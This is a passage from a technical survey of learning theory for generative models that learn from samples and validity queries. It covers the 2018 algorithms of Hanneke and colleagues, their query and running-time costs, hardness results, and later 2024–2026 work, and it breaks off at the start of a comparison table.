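For small problems, an exponential query count can be lower than a polynomial one. In the box problem with 60 dimensions, a proper learner needs at least about 44,000 queries, while the proof's upper bound for Algorithm 1 is about 4.5 billion. With 600 dimensions, the proper learner needs about 4 × 10^47 queries, while Algorithm 1 needs at most about 4 × 10^12.

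Human judges raise two further problems, the first of which is delay. All the queries in a round can go out at once, but the rounds have to run one after another because each depends on the previous round's answers. If the judges take a day to return each batch, 640 rounds take almost two years.

The second is error. The proof requires that the list never rule out q\*, but if a judge rejects even one valid output that q\* can generate, the routine will never return q\* again. With 5 million queries per round, a rate of one mistaken rejection in a million would produce several such errors. Mistaken acceptances do less damage, because the algorithm adds nothing to the list after an acceptance and may find the same region again with another query.

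### Infinite classes

The proof takes a union over all models in Q, so it works only if Q is finite. For infinite classes, Hanneke and colleagues prove a second version, Theorem 5, which replaces log|Q| with two other measures of complexity.

The first is the VC dimension of the supports, D, which controls the number of queries. The learner has to find an invalid point in the support of every model that overlaps too much with the invalid outputs of q_i. If the supports have VC dimension D, the sets of invalid points within them have a VC dimension of at most D. A classical result then shows that one batch of random queries is enough for all the models at once. The theorem sets T on the order of (R · D/ε2) · log(1/ε2), so the total number of queries is on the order of

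(M² · D/(ε1² · ε2)) · log(1/ε2).

(Applied directly, the classical result gives log(R/ε2) in place of log(1/ε2). The two have the same order unless M/ε1 is extremely large compared with 1/ε2.)

The second measure, the fat-shattering dimension, controls the number of samples. For a class of numerical functions and a margin γ, it is the size of the largest set of points that can each be given a threshold so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class is on the required side of every threshold by at least γ. The functions here are the losses L(q(x)), one for each model q, and γ is proportional to ε1/M. The learner needs on the order of s · (M²/ε1²) · log(M/ε1) samples, where s is the fat-shattering dimension at this margin.

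The supports of boxes in d dimensions have VC dimension 2d, even with real-valued coordinates. At fixed tolerances, the number of queries therefore grows only linearly with d, whereas a proper learner needs exponentially many.

Every proper learner fails on the hidden-item example with infinitely many items, but Algorithm 1 needs only a fixed number of queries, however many items there are. This is because no support contains two of the items, so the VC dimension is 1.

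The results also hold for continuous outputs, such as points in space, if the learner can sample from each model and test whether a point is in its support.

### What the agnostic guarantee promises

The guarantee holds for any true distribution p over valid outputs, any division of outputs into valid and invalid, and any class Q that contains at least one valid model. But it ensures only that the result will be nearly as good as the best valid model in Q, which may be poor.

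On the grid, Algorithm 1 returns the top row or the left column, although a mixture of the two is also valid and has about half the loss. The algorithm is an improper learner, but it does not search for this mixture because it returns a distribution outside the class only if it runs out of rounds.

The output can be much worse than this. If the only valid model in a class of text generators always produces the same sentence, its loss may be close to M, yet a learner that returns it still meets the guarantee. The learner can detect this by estimating its output's loss on fresh samples. Since a successful run comes within ε1 of q\*, a high loss means that the class has no good valid model, so searching it further would not help.

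The guarantee also places no direct limit on how often the fallback appears. If 95% of q_i's outputs are invalid and ε2 is 0.01, at least 94% of the final outputs will be the fallback, so someone using the model to write programs would mostly get the same program. This barely affects the log-loss, which depends only on the probability the model assigns to each real example.

If Q contains no valid model, there is no benchmark and the guarantee does not apply. This limits its use for neural language models, which usually give every possible string at least a tiny probability. A single known invalid string is then in the support of every model in the class, so the routine has no model to return. The partial-validity version of the task avoids this by letting the comparison model produce some invalid outputs.

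Later work shows that an agnostic guarantee for generation depends on what the learner competes against. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) studies learners that compete with a collection of languages, where a language is a set of strings. It notes that the "generation error" of a language is unclear when the data may not fit any language in the collection. A set of strings does not generate anything, so it has no error rate for the learner to match. The 2018 task avoids this difficulty because its comparison models are distributions, whose loss and invalidity are well defined.

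*No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) also uses a class of languages, but it evaluates a generator by its regret. The generator sees examples one at a time and produces an output at each step. Regret compares the number of outputs that fall outside a language with the number of examples that do, so a generator does well if its outputs fit the language about as well as the examples do. This requires no validity oracle, but it measures validity only through the languages in the class. The 2018 guarantee allows any set of outputs to be valid, including one that no model in Q resembles.

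The learner needs queries because it can assume so little. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) show that a similar loop works without an oracle under stronger assumptions. The data are uniform over an unknown set of n-bit strings from a known class. The learner starts with a set from the class that contains all the examples. If this guess is much larger than the true set, nearly all strings drawn at random from it lie outside the true set, so the learner can treat them as negative examples. It then fits a new set, intersects it with the earlier guesses, and repeats. Each round at least halves the size of the guess, so n rounds are enough to bring it within a polynomial factor of the true size. A further procedure removes most of the excess.

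In the 2018 setting, the learner can't label its own outputs this way, because an output that looks nothing like the examples may still be valid.

### Why queries help here and not in agnostic classification

*On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* (Feldman, 2009) proved that, for binary classification, if an efficient algorithm can learn a class agnostically with membership queries, an efficient algorithm can also do so from random examples alone. This confirmed a conjecture Kearns, Schapire and Sellie made in 1994. The theorem is about running time, because when the VC dimension is finite, a learner with unlimited time can always learn from random examples alone.

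It applies only to distribution-independent learning, in which a single algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs. The proof shows how a learner without an oracle can run the query algorithm anyway:

1. Draw a large set of labelled examples. If an input appears once with each label, remove the pair, because every rule gets exactly one of the two right.
2. Invent a target function that agrees with the remaining examples and labels every other input positive.
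3. Run the query algorithm on this invented function, with inputs drawn at random from the remaining examples. The learner knows the whole function, so it can answer every query itself.

The algorithm returns a rule that is nearly the best possible on the examples. With on the order of (D · log(D/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where D is the VC dimension of the rules involved, this rule is also nearly the best on the true distribution. The invented labels don't affect which rule fits the sample best, because they apply only to inputs outside the sample. The algorithm must be distribution-independent because it runs on the sample rather than the original distribution.

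When the distribution is fixed in advance, queries can help. Feldman constructed a class that is efficiently learnable with queries over uniformly random strings of n bits, but not from random examples alone. This result assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, and it covers error tolerances down to a polynomial limit chosen in advance. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) gives the more natural example of functions that depend on only k of the n bits. With queries, an algorithm can learn these over uniform inputs in time 2^O(k) · poly(n). Without queries, a broad family of methods needs n^Ω(k) time, and so do all methods if a standard conjecture about learning from noisy data is true.

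Lange and Qiao also studied a task between these two cases, testable learning, in which the learner may decline to answer if the data lack some required property. They found that queries again give little advantage. If an algorithm can agnostically learn a class in this way with queries, another can learn it over the same distribution from random examples alone, with at most a polynomial increase in running time. But the second algorithm does not have to test for the property, and whether queries can speed up testable learning itself remains open.

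Feldman's argument fails for generation because the learner can't safely invent the answers. Invalidity depends on the model's own outputs, so the answers also matter outside the sample. If the learner assumes that everything it hasn't seen is valid, it will accept the whole grid, even though 81% of the grid's outputs are invalid. If it assumes that everything it hasn't seen is invalid, it will reject every model that can generate anything new, which in the hidden-item example means the whole class.

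Real answers can also provide information that samples do not. Suppose a company's records contain 30-digit serial numbers, half of them red and half blue. Every possible number of one colour is valid, but only one in ten of the other colour is, and the learner doesn't know which colour is which. The class has two models, one that generates any red number and one that generates any blue number. A sample of a few thousand records will almost certainly contain no repeats and will look the same in both cases, and the two models have the same loss, so the learner can't tell from the records which model generates only valid numbers. It can be almost certain after querying ten random red numbers, because if only one in ten red numbers were valid, the chance that all ten would be valid is one in ten billion.

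## 2018: where the computing cost arises

A learner that needs few queries can still take impractically long to work out which model to test or return. According to Hanneke and colleagues, their Algorithm 1, which competes with the best fully valid model, runs in polynomial time if the optimisation routine and two simpler operations are fast. Their Algorithm 2, which handles partial validity, needs only polynomially many samples and queries, but it works through a list of every model in the class, which can be exponentially long.

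### The running time of Algorithm 1

The theorem for Algorithm 1 gives a running time polynomial in M, 1/ε1, 1/ε2 and log|Q|, provided that each of these operations counts as a single step:

- calling the optimisation routine;
- generating an output from a model that the routine has returned;
- checking whether such a model can generate a given point.

Generating and checking take little computation for many classes. A model can generate a formula one character at a time, and it can produce any formula whose characters all have nonzero probability. Checking whether a point is in a box requires comparing each coordinate with its allowed range.

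The finished distribution is also quick to use. Even in the earlier example with 2^100 models and 640 rounds, each output requires checking at most 639 later models to see whether any of them can generate it.

The optimisation routine is the part that may take too long. On the 10 by 10 grid, it can try all 3,025 rectangles. With 2^100 models it can't try them all, so it needs a faster method that uses the structure of the class, and some classes probably have no such method.

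### When the optimisation routine is hard

The loss from the exponential lower bound is 1 for a real example that the model can't generate and 0 for one that it can. With this loss and boxes in d dimensions, the routine has to find the box that contains the most real examples and no known invalid point, which is the maximum box problem. *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* (2002) reports that this problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions but is NP-complete in general. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

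A proof by Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, shows where the difficulty comes from. They start with the problem of finding a large independent set in a graph, which is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. With zeros and ones swapped, their construction gives each vertex its own coordinate:

- The real examples are the unit vectors, one for each vertex.
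- The known invalid points correspond to the edges. Each has ones at the two ends of its edge and zeros elsewhere.

As in the lower bound for boxes, a box that contains at least two unit vectors is determined by which coordinates it leaves free. It contains a vertex's unit vector if that vertex's coordinate is free, and an edge's invalid point if the coordinates of both ends are free. A box therefore avoids all the invalid points exactly when its free coordinates form an independent set, and the best box corresponds to the largest such set.

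For example, if five vertices form a ring, no independent set has more than two vertices, so the best box covers two of the five real examples. The routine could try all 32 sets of vertices in this case. With 100 vertices there are about 10^30 sets. Known algorithms can skip most of them, but none runs in polynomial time on every graph.

The result holds for the worst case, and inputs in real applications may be easier. *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* also gives a branch-and-bound algorithm, which divides the possible boxes into groups and discards any group that can't contain a box better than the best found so far. It reports tests of the algorithm on nine data sets, seven of them from a standard machine learning repository.

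For single boxes, the routine is hard only when no box covers all the data. If one does, the smallest box around the data is the answer, and it takes little time to find it and confirm that it contains no invalid point. For unions of two boxes, even this case is hard. Pitt and Valiant proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any union of k boxes contains all the real examples and none of the invalid points, for every fixed k of at least 2. (They state this for logical formulas called k-term DNF, in which each term describes a box of points with coordinates 0 and 1.)

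For k = 2, their proof uses the problem of colouring a set of elements red or blue so that no group on a given list is all one colour. Each element again has a unit vector as its real example, and each group has an invalid point with ones at its members. Given a valid colouring, one box can leave the red coordinates free and the other box the blue coordinates. The boxes then cover every unit vector, and a box would contain a group's invalid point only if the whole group had that box's colour. Pitt and Valiant also prove the converse, so a routine that finds a suitable union of boxes solves the colouring problem.

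### A hard routine does not make the task hard

The independent-set construction also gives a complete learning task. The data are uniform over the unit vectors, and a point is invalid if it has ones at both ends of some edge. The following comparison is not in the 2018 paper.

Suppose a proper learner must return a box with invalidity at most 0.2 and a loss less than 1/n above the best, where n is the number of vertices. To meet the loss requirement, the box must leave at least as many coordinates free as the largest independent set has vertices. If both ends of an edge were free, a quarter of the outputs would have ones at both and be invalid, exceeding the 0.2 limit. The free coordinates must therefore form a largest independent set, so a fast proper learner would solve an NP-hard problem.

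The learner could be given the whole graph and answer every validity query itself, so the difficulty here is entirely computational. The exponential lower bound for boxes instead arises because the learner lacks information.

An improper learner can easily do the same task with the mixture that solved the earlier box problem, which picks at random among the boxes with a single free coordinate and generates from the chosen box. On the ring of five vertices, this gives a loss of 0, compared with 0.6 for the best single box, and the learner never has to find an independent set.

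To prove that a learning task is hard, a researcher has to show that any fast learner for it would solve another problem believed to be hard. Showing that one step of one algorithm is hard is not enough, because another algorithm may avoid that step.

Pitt and Valiant found the same thing in classification. A learner that has to describe its rule as a union of k boxes faces the NP-hard problem above. For k of at least 4, the task is still hard if the learner may use up to 2k − 3 boxes. But it becomes easy if the learner may instead use a list of conditions that must all hold, each of which requires at least one of k coordinates to have a particular value. For example, the union of two boxes "(a and b) or (c and d)" is equivalent to the four conditions "a or c", "a or d", "b or c" and "b or d".

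The learner starts with every possible condition of this kind and deletes each one that a valid example violates. With k = 2 and 100 coordinates, there are about 20,000 conditions to check. This is only partly parallel to generation, because a rule that recognises valid points does not by itself provide a way to sample them.

Hardness that applies to every learner, whatever form its output takes, usually rests on cryptographic assumptions.

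### Why partial validity needs a different algorithm

Algorithm 1 relies on one invalid point being enough to rule out a model permanently. Under partial validity, the comparison model q\* may itself generate invalid points with probability up to α, possibly including many of those the learner finds.

Suppose α is 0.02 and there are 1,000 invalid strings. A model that gives each of them a probability of 0.00001 has an invalidity of 0.01, which is allowed, but one that gives each a probability of 0.0001 has an invalidity of 0.1, which is too high. Both models can generate the same strings, so no list of forbidden strings can exclude one model and keep the other. The learner has to limit the total probability of the invalid strings, and the 2018 optimisation routine cannot express such a limit.

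Algorithm 1's final filter also stops working. It keeps an output of the chosen model if at least one later model can generate it. Suppose 30% of the chosen model's outputs are invalid, and each later model can generate only some of these, equal to 2% of the chosen model's outputs. If fifteen later models each generate a different 2%, the filter lets the entire 30% through.

### Algorithm 2

Algorithm 2 replaces the list of invalid points with a list of surviving models, S. It tests them together through their uniform mixture μ, which picks a model from S at random and generates one output from it. Testing them together keeps the number of queries down, because testing 2^100 models one at a time would take at least 2^100 queries.

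The truncated mixture uses a cutoff K = 3M/ε1 to limit how far any one model's probability for an output may exceed the mixture's. If the picked model gives its output at least K times the probability that the mixture μ gives it, a fixed valid point replaces the output.

1. Use samples from p to estimate the loss of every model in Q to within ε1/3.
2. Set a loss limit ℓ, starting at 0.
3. Let S contain every model whose estimated loss is at most ℓ.
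4. Generate a batch of outputs from μ and query them all.
5. Estimate the invalidity of the truncated mixture. If the estimate is at most α + 4ε2/5, return the truncated mixture and stop.
6. Otherwise, use the same answers to estimate the invalidity of each surviving model after truncation. Remove every model whose estimate is above α + ε2/5, and go back to step 4.
7. If S is empty, raise ℓ by ε1/3 and go back to step 3.

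The four models from the hand-worked run of Algorithm 1 show the effect of α. Model A has a loss of 1.61 and an invalidity of 0.20, B has 1.79 and 0.33, C has 3.54 and 0.25, and D has 5.35 and 0. This example takes ε2 to be 0.05 and all estimates to be exact. With four models, none can exceed the mixture by more than a factor of four, so truncation has no effect.

If α is 0.2, the algorithm returns A as soon as the loss limit passes 1.61. If α is 0.1, A fails the stopping test, which requires an invalidity of at most 0.14, so the algorithm keeps raising the limit until S contains all four models. Their mixture has an invalidity of about 0.20 and also fails. Step 6 then removes A, B and C, and the algorithm returns D. Allowing one invalid output in five instead of one in ten reduces the loss from 5.35 to 1.61.

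In the hidden-item example with a million models, each model generates its own item half the time, a million times as often as the mixture generates that item. Truncation therefore replaces every item with the fixed valid point, and the truncated mixture passes the first test without the learner finding the valid item.

The pseudocode in the 2018 preprint truncates slightly differently. It keeps an output with probability equal to the share of surviving models that give it a probability below the cutoff, whichever model generated it. For a hidden item, that share is nearly 1, because all the other models give the item probability zero. Almost half of the outputs would be invalid, so the stopping test would fail if α is 0.1. Each model's own item is above the cutoff, so step 6 would remove no model and the loop would never end. The proof uses the version described here, which does not have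 this problem.

### Why each round removes a fraction of the models

The algorithm estimates a single model's invalidity from outputs of the mixture by weighting the oracle's answers. If a model gives an output three times the probability that the mixture does, the oracle's answer counts three times in the model's estimate. Without truncation, one answer could count as many times as there are survivors, and the estimate would be useless. With truncation, an answer counts fewer than K times, where K is 60 if M is 10 and ε1 is 0.5. A batch on the order of (K²/ε2²) · log|Q| queries, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to estimate the invalidity of all survivors to within ε2/5.

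Suppose the stopping test fails. The estimate was above α + 4ε2/5 and is accurate to within ε2/5, so the true invalidity of the truncated mixture is above α + 3ε2/5. This invalidity is the average over the surviving models after truncation. Let f be the fraction of survivors with an invalidity above α + 2ε2/5. Those models contribute at most f to the average, since no invalidity exceeds 1, and the others contribute at most α + 2ε2/5. Hence

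α + 3ε2/5 < f + α + 2ε2/5,

which means that f is more than ε2/5. Step 6 removes all of these models, because even an estimate that is too low by ε2/5 puts them above the threshold. It never removes q\*, whose invalidity is at most α and can only fall through truncation.

Each round therefore removes at least a fraction ε2/5 of the survivors, so none would be left after about (5/ε2) · log|Q| rounds. But q\* always survives, so once the loss limit is high enough to admit it, the algorithm must return something before that many rounds have passed.

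### Where convexity of the loss comes in

The algorithm returns a mixture, so the proof requires that mixing low-loss models produces a low-loss distribution. This is true if the loss function L is convex, because the penalty for the average of several probabilities is then no higher than the average of their penalties (Jensen's inequality).

The capped log-loss, min(M, log 1/q(x)), is not convex. With M = 10, the cap applies to probabilities below about 0.000045. Suppose half the survivors give a real example a probability of 0.00006 and the others give it zero. Their average penalty is 9.86, but their mixture gives the example a probability of 0.00003 and has a penalty of 10. Hanneke and colleagues offer log(1/(q(x) + e^(−M))) as a convex alternative. It is also bounded by M and is at most log 2 (about 0.69) below the capped log-loss.

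Truncation can also raise the loss, because it removes some real examples from some models. For any example, at most a fraction 1/K of the survivors can give it at least K times the average probability. Each such survivor can add at most M to the penalty, so truncation raises the loss by at most M/K, which is ε1/3. The other three errors come from estimating the loss of q\*, estimating the losses of the survivors, and raising ℓ in steps. If the learner keeps each of the four errors to at most ε1/4, the total is at most ε1.

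### The cost of Algorithm 2

Theorem 4 in the 2018 paper states that, for a convex loss, Algorithm 2 succeeds with probability at least 3/4. It needs on the order of (M²/ε1²) · log|Q| samples, the same as Algorithm 1. The number of queries is on the order of

M³ · log²|Q| / (ε1³ · ε2³),

multiplied by the logarithm of M · log|Q| / (ε1 · ε2). The formula comes from multiplying the number of loss limits (about 3M/ε1), the number of rounds for each limit and the number of queries in each round.

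With M = 10, ε1 = 0.5, ε2 = 0.01 and 2^100 models, this comes to about 4 × 10^13 queries, even without the constants and the logarithmic factor. A compiler that checks 1,000 programs a second would need about 1,200 years to answer them. The corresponding formula for Algorithm 1 gives 2.8 million queries. A model's weights average at most 1, even though a single weight can be close to K, so using Bernstein's inequality in the proof would reduce the number of queries by a factor on the order of M/ε1, which is 20 here.

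The running time is a much greater obstacle. The class has about 10^30 models, and the first step estimates the loss of every one. To truncate a single output, the algorithm must compute the mixture's probability for it, which is an average over all surviving models. A computer that evaluated 10^18 models a second would take about 40,000 years to compute one such average. Generating each output from the finished distribution also requires this average.

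Averaging over a random sample of survivors would be faster, but the learner would need a way to draw that sample without listing every survivor. The optimisation routine doesn't provide one, because it returns only the model with the lowest loss. A random sample could also miss the few models that account for most of an output's probability, which are the models truncation is meant to catch.

For infinite classes, Hanneke and colleagues replace the list with a finite selection that contains a close match for every model, and the allowed invalidity rises to α + 2ε2. The selection can still be exponentially large, because the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to the fat-shattering dimension of Q, up to a logarithmic factor.

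### Fractional validity and the "no answer" symbol

Algorithm 2 also works if validity is a matter of degree. The oracle can give each output an invalidity between 0 and 1 instead of answering yes or no, and a model's invalidity is then the average over its outputs. For example, if three out of ten people reject a sentence, its invalidity could be 0.3.

The algorithm still needs a fallback with an invalidity of exactly 0. A training example may no longer qualify because some judges might reject it, so the 2018 paper suggests a dummy symbol that stands for "no answer". A model that never answered would then get a perfect score if invalidity were the only measure. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about a language model that always replies "I don't know", which makes no errors if that reply counts as valid. In Algorithm 2, the loss guarantee prevents the model from never answering when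 the comparison model covers the data well. The symbol can still be common, and it would make up half of the outputs in the hidden-item example.

Algorithm 2 uses averages, so it is less sensitive to judges' mistakes than Algorithm 1, which permanently discards q\* if a judge rejects one of q\*'s valid outputs. If judges wrongly reject 1% of valid outputs at random, q\*'s measured invalidity rises by at most one percentage point, which the learner can allow for by raising α by 0.01.

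### Is the 2018 method computationally efficient?

In their 2025 paper on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues describe the 2018 method as statistically efficient but "not computationally efficient". They do not say which algorithm they mean, although Adam Kalai co-wrote both papers. The description fits Algorithm 2 as written but is too strong for Algorithm 1, which runs in polynomial time for any class with a fast optimisation routine.

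The description is fairer for language models, the subject of the 2025 paper. Neural language models are rarely fully valid, so the partial-validity version of the task is usually the one that applies to them, and Algorithm 2 is the only method for that version in the 2018 paper. But the fact that Algorithm 2 is slow does not show that every method for partial validity must be slow.

Hanneke and colleagues ask whether a computationally efficient algorithm for partial validity exists when the learner has an optimisation routine, and they call this an important open question. It still appears to be open. Rittler and Chaudhuri wrote in 2024 that the 2018 paper was the only theoretical work they knew of on this form of the learning task, and their own results compare the learner with a fully valid model.

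A stronger routine could minimise the loss plus a penalty for the total probability a model gives to known invalid points. This could distinguish the two models above that generate the same 1,000 invalid strings at different rates. But the routine could keep returning models whose invalid outputs lie where no earlier model generated anything, as in the hidden-item example. An efficient algorithm would need to stop after polynomially many rounds, as Algorithm 1 does with its filter, without letting the invalid outputs allowed to each model add up.

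## 2024: cases in which validity costs few queries or none

The 2018 results assume very little about the data, the valid set or the loss. Rittler and Chaudhuri attribute the high query counts to this generality and examine how many fewer queries a learner needs under stronger assumptions. If p lies in Q and the loss is the log-loss, the learner needs no queries. If p may lie outside Q but a simple rule separates valid outputs from invalid ones, the learner can find such a rule with far fewer queries than Algorithm 1 uses.

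### When the model class contains the true distribution

The choice of loss matters even when p lies in Q. Suppose the class of rectangles on the 10 by 10 grid also contains p. The loss from the exponential lower bound is 0 for any real example the model can generate, so p and the whole grid both score 0. A learner that minimises this loss could therefore return the whole grid, which has an invalidity of 0.81. Under the log-loss, p scores 2.94 and the whole grid 4.61. Among losses that depend only on the probability a model gives to the observed example, the log-loss is the only one that always ranks p strictly ahead of every other distribution.

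With enough data, ERM should therefore return a model close to p. A model's invalidity can't exceed its total variation distance from p, so a model within ε2 of p meets the validity requirement.

The obvious way to bound the total variation distance is Pinsker's inequality, which says that the distance is at most √(KL/2). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the amount by which q's log-loss exceeds p's. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01 this way, the excess loss must be at most 0.0002. The number of samples needed to estimate a loss grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so this method would need a number of samples that grows as 1/ε2⁴. With 2^100 models and ε2 = 0.01, it would need about 7 billion samples.

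Comparing likelihoods directly takes fewer samples. Rittler and Chaudhuri reprove a known result that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough for p to have a higher likelihood than a given model at distance ε. This reduces the 7 billion to about 700,000. But the bound is the same for invalid models as for any others at that distance, even though invalid models are easier to rule out.

To see why, take a model q with invalidity above ε2 and draw n samples from p. ERM can prefer q to p only if q gives this set of samples at least as much probability as p does. The total probability of all such sets under p is then no greater than their total probability under q. Every one of them consists of n valid outputs, and q generates n valid outputs in a row with probability below

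(1 − ε2)^n ≤ e^(−ε2·n).

A model that is 1% invalid has less than a one in 20,000 chance of beating p after 1,000 samples. Summing over all models in Q gives a bound of |Q| · e^(−ε2·n), which is at most δ once n reaches (log|Q| + log(1/δ))/ε2. The required n now scales as 1/ε2, as in the check of a finished model, but the learner makes no queries.

Rittler and Chaudhuri's Lemma 5 combines the two likelihood arguments. With on the order of

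(log|Q| + log(1/δ)) / min(ε1², ε2)

valid samples, ERM returns a model within total variation distance ε1 of p and with invalidity at most ε2. For |Q| = 2^100, ε1 = 0.5 and ε2 = 0.01, this is about 7,000 samples, leaving out constants and δ. The same number would be enough for ε1 = 0.1, because 0.1² is also 0.01.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that leads to the same result more quickly. The squared Hellinger distance between p and q is the sum of (√p(x) − √q(x))² over all outputs x. When p lies in Q, the distance between p and the maximum-likelihood model is at most 2 · log(|Q|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. An invalid output has p(x) = 0, so it adds q(x) to the sum, and all the invalid outputs together add Inv(q). The same bound therefore applies to the model's invalidity, regardless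 of how long the outputs are.

### Keeping the log-loss finite

In Lemma 5, ε1 bounds the total variation distance, but a model can be very close to p in this distance and still have infinite log-loss. Suppose p gives some rare output a probability of one in a million, and Q contains a copy of p that omits this output and spreads its probability over the others. The rare output will almost certainly not appear in 7,000 samples. ERM then selects the copy, because it gives every sampled output slightly more probability. The copy is fully valid and differs from p by one part in a million, but its log-loss is infinite. With the loss capped at M = 10, the omitted output would contribute only about 0.00001 to the loss.

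Rittler and Chaudhuri keep the uncapped loss finite by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution u:

q̂ = (1 − ε/8) · q_ERM + (ε/8) · u, where ε = min(ε1, ε2).

In the running example, the uniform part has a weight of 0.00125, so one output in 800 is a random point. Even if all these points are invalid, they add only 0.00125 to the invalidity. The mixture gives every output a density of at least 0.00125 relative to the uniform distribution, so the penalty for any real example the ERM model missed is at most log 800, or about 6.7. The ERM model misses few real examples because it is close to p.

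This result, Theorem 1, requires each model's density to lie between fixed limits α and β wherever it is not zero. The stated sample count is Lemma 5's multiplied by log²(1/min(ε1, ε2, α)), up to smaller factors. If α is at least 0.01, this gives about 147,000 samples. The end of the proof gives a sharper bound, in which the extra factor multiplies only the loss term, bringing the total back to about 7,000. These figures leave out constants, which matter a lot here. With constants included, Lemma 5 needs about 14,000 samples, while the proof of Theorem 1 requires ERM to come within 0.0094 of p, which takes about 1.6 million samples by the proof's estimate.

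### How many samples a learner without queries needs

Theorem 2 shows that the 1/ε2 rate is the best possible for a proper learner that makes no queries. For ε2 = 0.01, the proof uses a class of two models, one uniform from 0 to 0.98 and the other from 0.02 to 1. Either could be p, and only the numbers in p's support are valid. If the learner picks the wrong model, 2% of its outputs are invalid. It can tell the models apart only when a sample falls within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and after 12 samples there is still a 78% chance that none has.

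With at most 1/(8ε2) samples, every such learner has some problem on which it exceeds ε2 with probability at least 1/4. The bound contains no log|Q| because its proof uses a class of only two models. It confirms the dependence on ε2 but, for a class of 2^100 models, leaves a wide gap between 12 samples and 7,000.

One query at 0.01 would show which model is right. An improper learner would need no samples or queries, because it could generate uniformly from 0.02 to 0.98, which is valid in both cases. With the log-loss capped at 10, its loss would be only about 0.18 higher than p's.

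### When a simple rule separates valid from invalid outputs

Rittler and Chaudhuri's other method drops the assumption that p lies in Q. The learner instead knows a class of yes-or-no rules, with VC dimension D, that contains the true division into valid and invalid outputs. It also knows a number γ such that every model in Q generates valid outputs with probability at least γ. It then does the following:

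1. Fit a model to samples from p by ERM, ignoring validity.
2. Generate outputs from the fitted model and query them all.
3. Draw some more samples from p, which need no queries because all of them are valid.
4. Choose a rule from the class that agrees with every answer and accepts every new sample.
5. Remove from the fitted model all outputs that the rule rejects, and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

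The result resembles filtering at deployment, except that a learned rule replaces the oracle. The rule needs to be accurate only on real data and on the fitted model's outputs. Rittler and Chaudhuri point out that this is unusual, since a learner normally can't choose the distribution its rule has to work on.

Theorem 3 covers any non-increasing loss between 0 and M. The number of queries is on the order of

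D · log(1/(γε2)) / (γε2),

plus a term for δ, and does not depend on ε1. The learner also needs on the order of M² · log|Q|/ε1² samples to fit the model and M · D · log(M/ε1)/ε1 to train the rule.

Removing outputs makes the real examples that the rule accepts more probable, so their penalties can't rise. Real examples that it rejects can each have a penalty of up to M, but step 3 keeps their share below ε1/(2M), so they add at most ε1/2 to the loss.

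The proof establishes more than the theorem states, because it compares the learner's output with the lowest-loss model in Q, whether or not that model is valid. On the grid, the benchmark would be the whole grid's loss of 4.61 instead of the top row's 5.95, and a perfect rule would turn the whole grid into p. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that Q contains a fully valid model, although Algorithm 1 requires one.

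### Why the fitted model must not be mostly invalid

Rescaling magnifies the rule's mistakes. Suppose the rule accepts all the valid outputs, plus some invalid ones that make up 0.5% of what the fitted model generates. If half of the fitted model's outputs are valid, the rule accepts 50.5% of all outputs, and about 1% of those it accepts are invalid. If only 1% are valid, it accepts 1.5% of all outputs, and a third of those are invalid. The proof therefore requires the rule's error rate on the fitted model's outputs to be at most γε2/2, which is 0.0025 in the first example and 0.00005 in the second.

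A corollary relaxes the condition so that only models whose loss is near the minimum need reasonable validity. In practice, the learner could measure the fitted model's validity with a few hundred queries before deciding how many more to make.

The two examples from the 2018 lower bounds show how much γ matters. In the hidden-item example, γ is 0.5 and a handful of queries is enough, although the same problem can defeat every proper learner. Each possible valid set contains 0 and one other item, so D = 1. ERM may return the model with item 7, for example. If a query then shows that item 7 is invalid, any rule that fits the answers rejects it, and the restricted model always outputs 0.

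In the 60-dimensional box problem, D is at most 51, but ERM returns the box with every coordinate free. Only about one in 65 million of its outputs is valid, and the formula gives more than seven trillion queries.

For the capped log-loss, Theorem 4 removes the need for γ. The learner mixes the fitted model with a known distribution that has some constant validity, giving this addition a weight of ε1/8. For text, the addition could simply return training examples, since all of them are valid. This puts a floor under the fitted model's validity, and the query count becomes

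D · log(1/(ε1ε2)) / (ε1ε2).

The theorem requires ε1 < 0.5. At ε1 = 0.4, with D = 70 and ε2 = 0.01, the formula gives about 97,000 queries. But the actual floor is 5%, and putting γ = 0.05 into Theorem 3 gives about 1.1 million. The resulting model can also produce little that is new. If only 0.1% of the fitted model's outputs are valid, about 98% of what remains after the restriction will be copies of training examples.

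### Fewer queries through active learning

The method generates its queries at random, and many of the answers will be predictable. An active learner instead queries only outputs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. To learn a rule, it typically needs on the order of D · θ · log(1/ε) queries, where ε is the allowed error and θ is the disagreement coefficient. Roughly, θ measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the candidates get closer to the true rule.

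With D = 70 and ε = γε2 = 0.005, a coefficient θ of 10 would reduce the count to about 3,700. If θ is at its maximum of 1/ε, or 200, active learning does not reduce the count at all. Rittler and Chaudhuri suggest this approach as a possibility but do not prove a bound for generation, because θ depends on both the class of rules and the distribution of outputs. Active learning would also bring back the delay between rounds, whereas the original method can send all its queries at once.

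### A learned filter for code

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes a practical system that learns filters from outputs an oracle has judged, then uses them to steer a language model away from invalid outputs as it writes. In one experiment with TypeScript, three rounds of learning raised the share of valid programs from 16.0% to 70.0%. The paper reports no loss on other measures of quality.

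The method did little for Gemma-12B, whose TypeScript was already 95.0% valid. Only 25 of its samples were invalid, too few to learn useful filters from. Removing rare errors requires generating enough outputs to observe them. The 25 invalid samples imply a total of about 500, whereas Theorem 3 with D = 70, γ = 0.95 and ε2 = 0.01 calls for about 34,000.

### The query counts side by side

The table uses |Q| = 2^100, M = 10, ε1 = 0.5 and ε2 = 0.01, and leaves out constants and δ.

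| Method | Main assumption | Valid samples | Queries |
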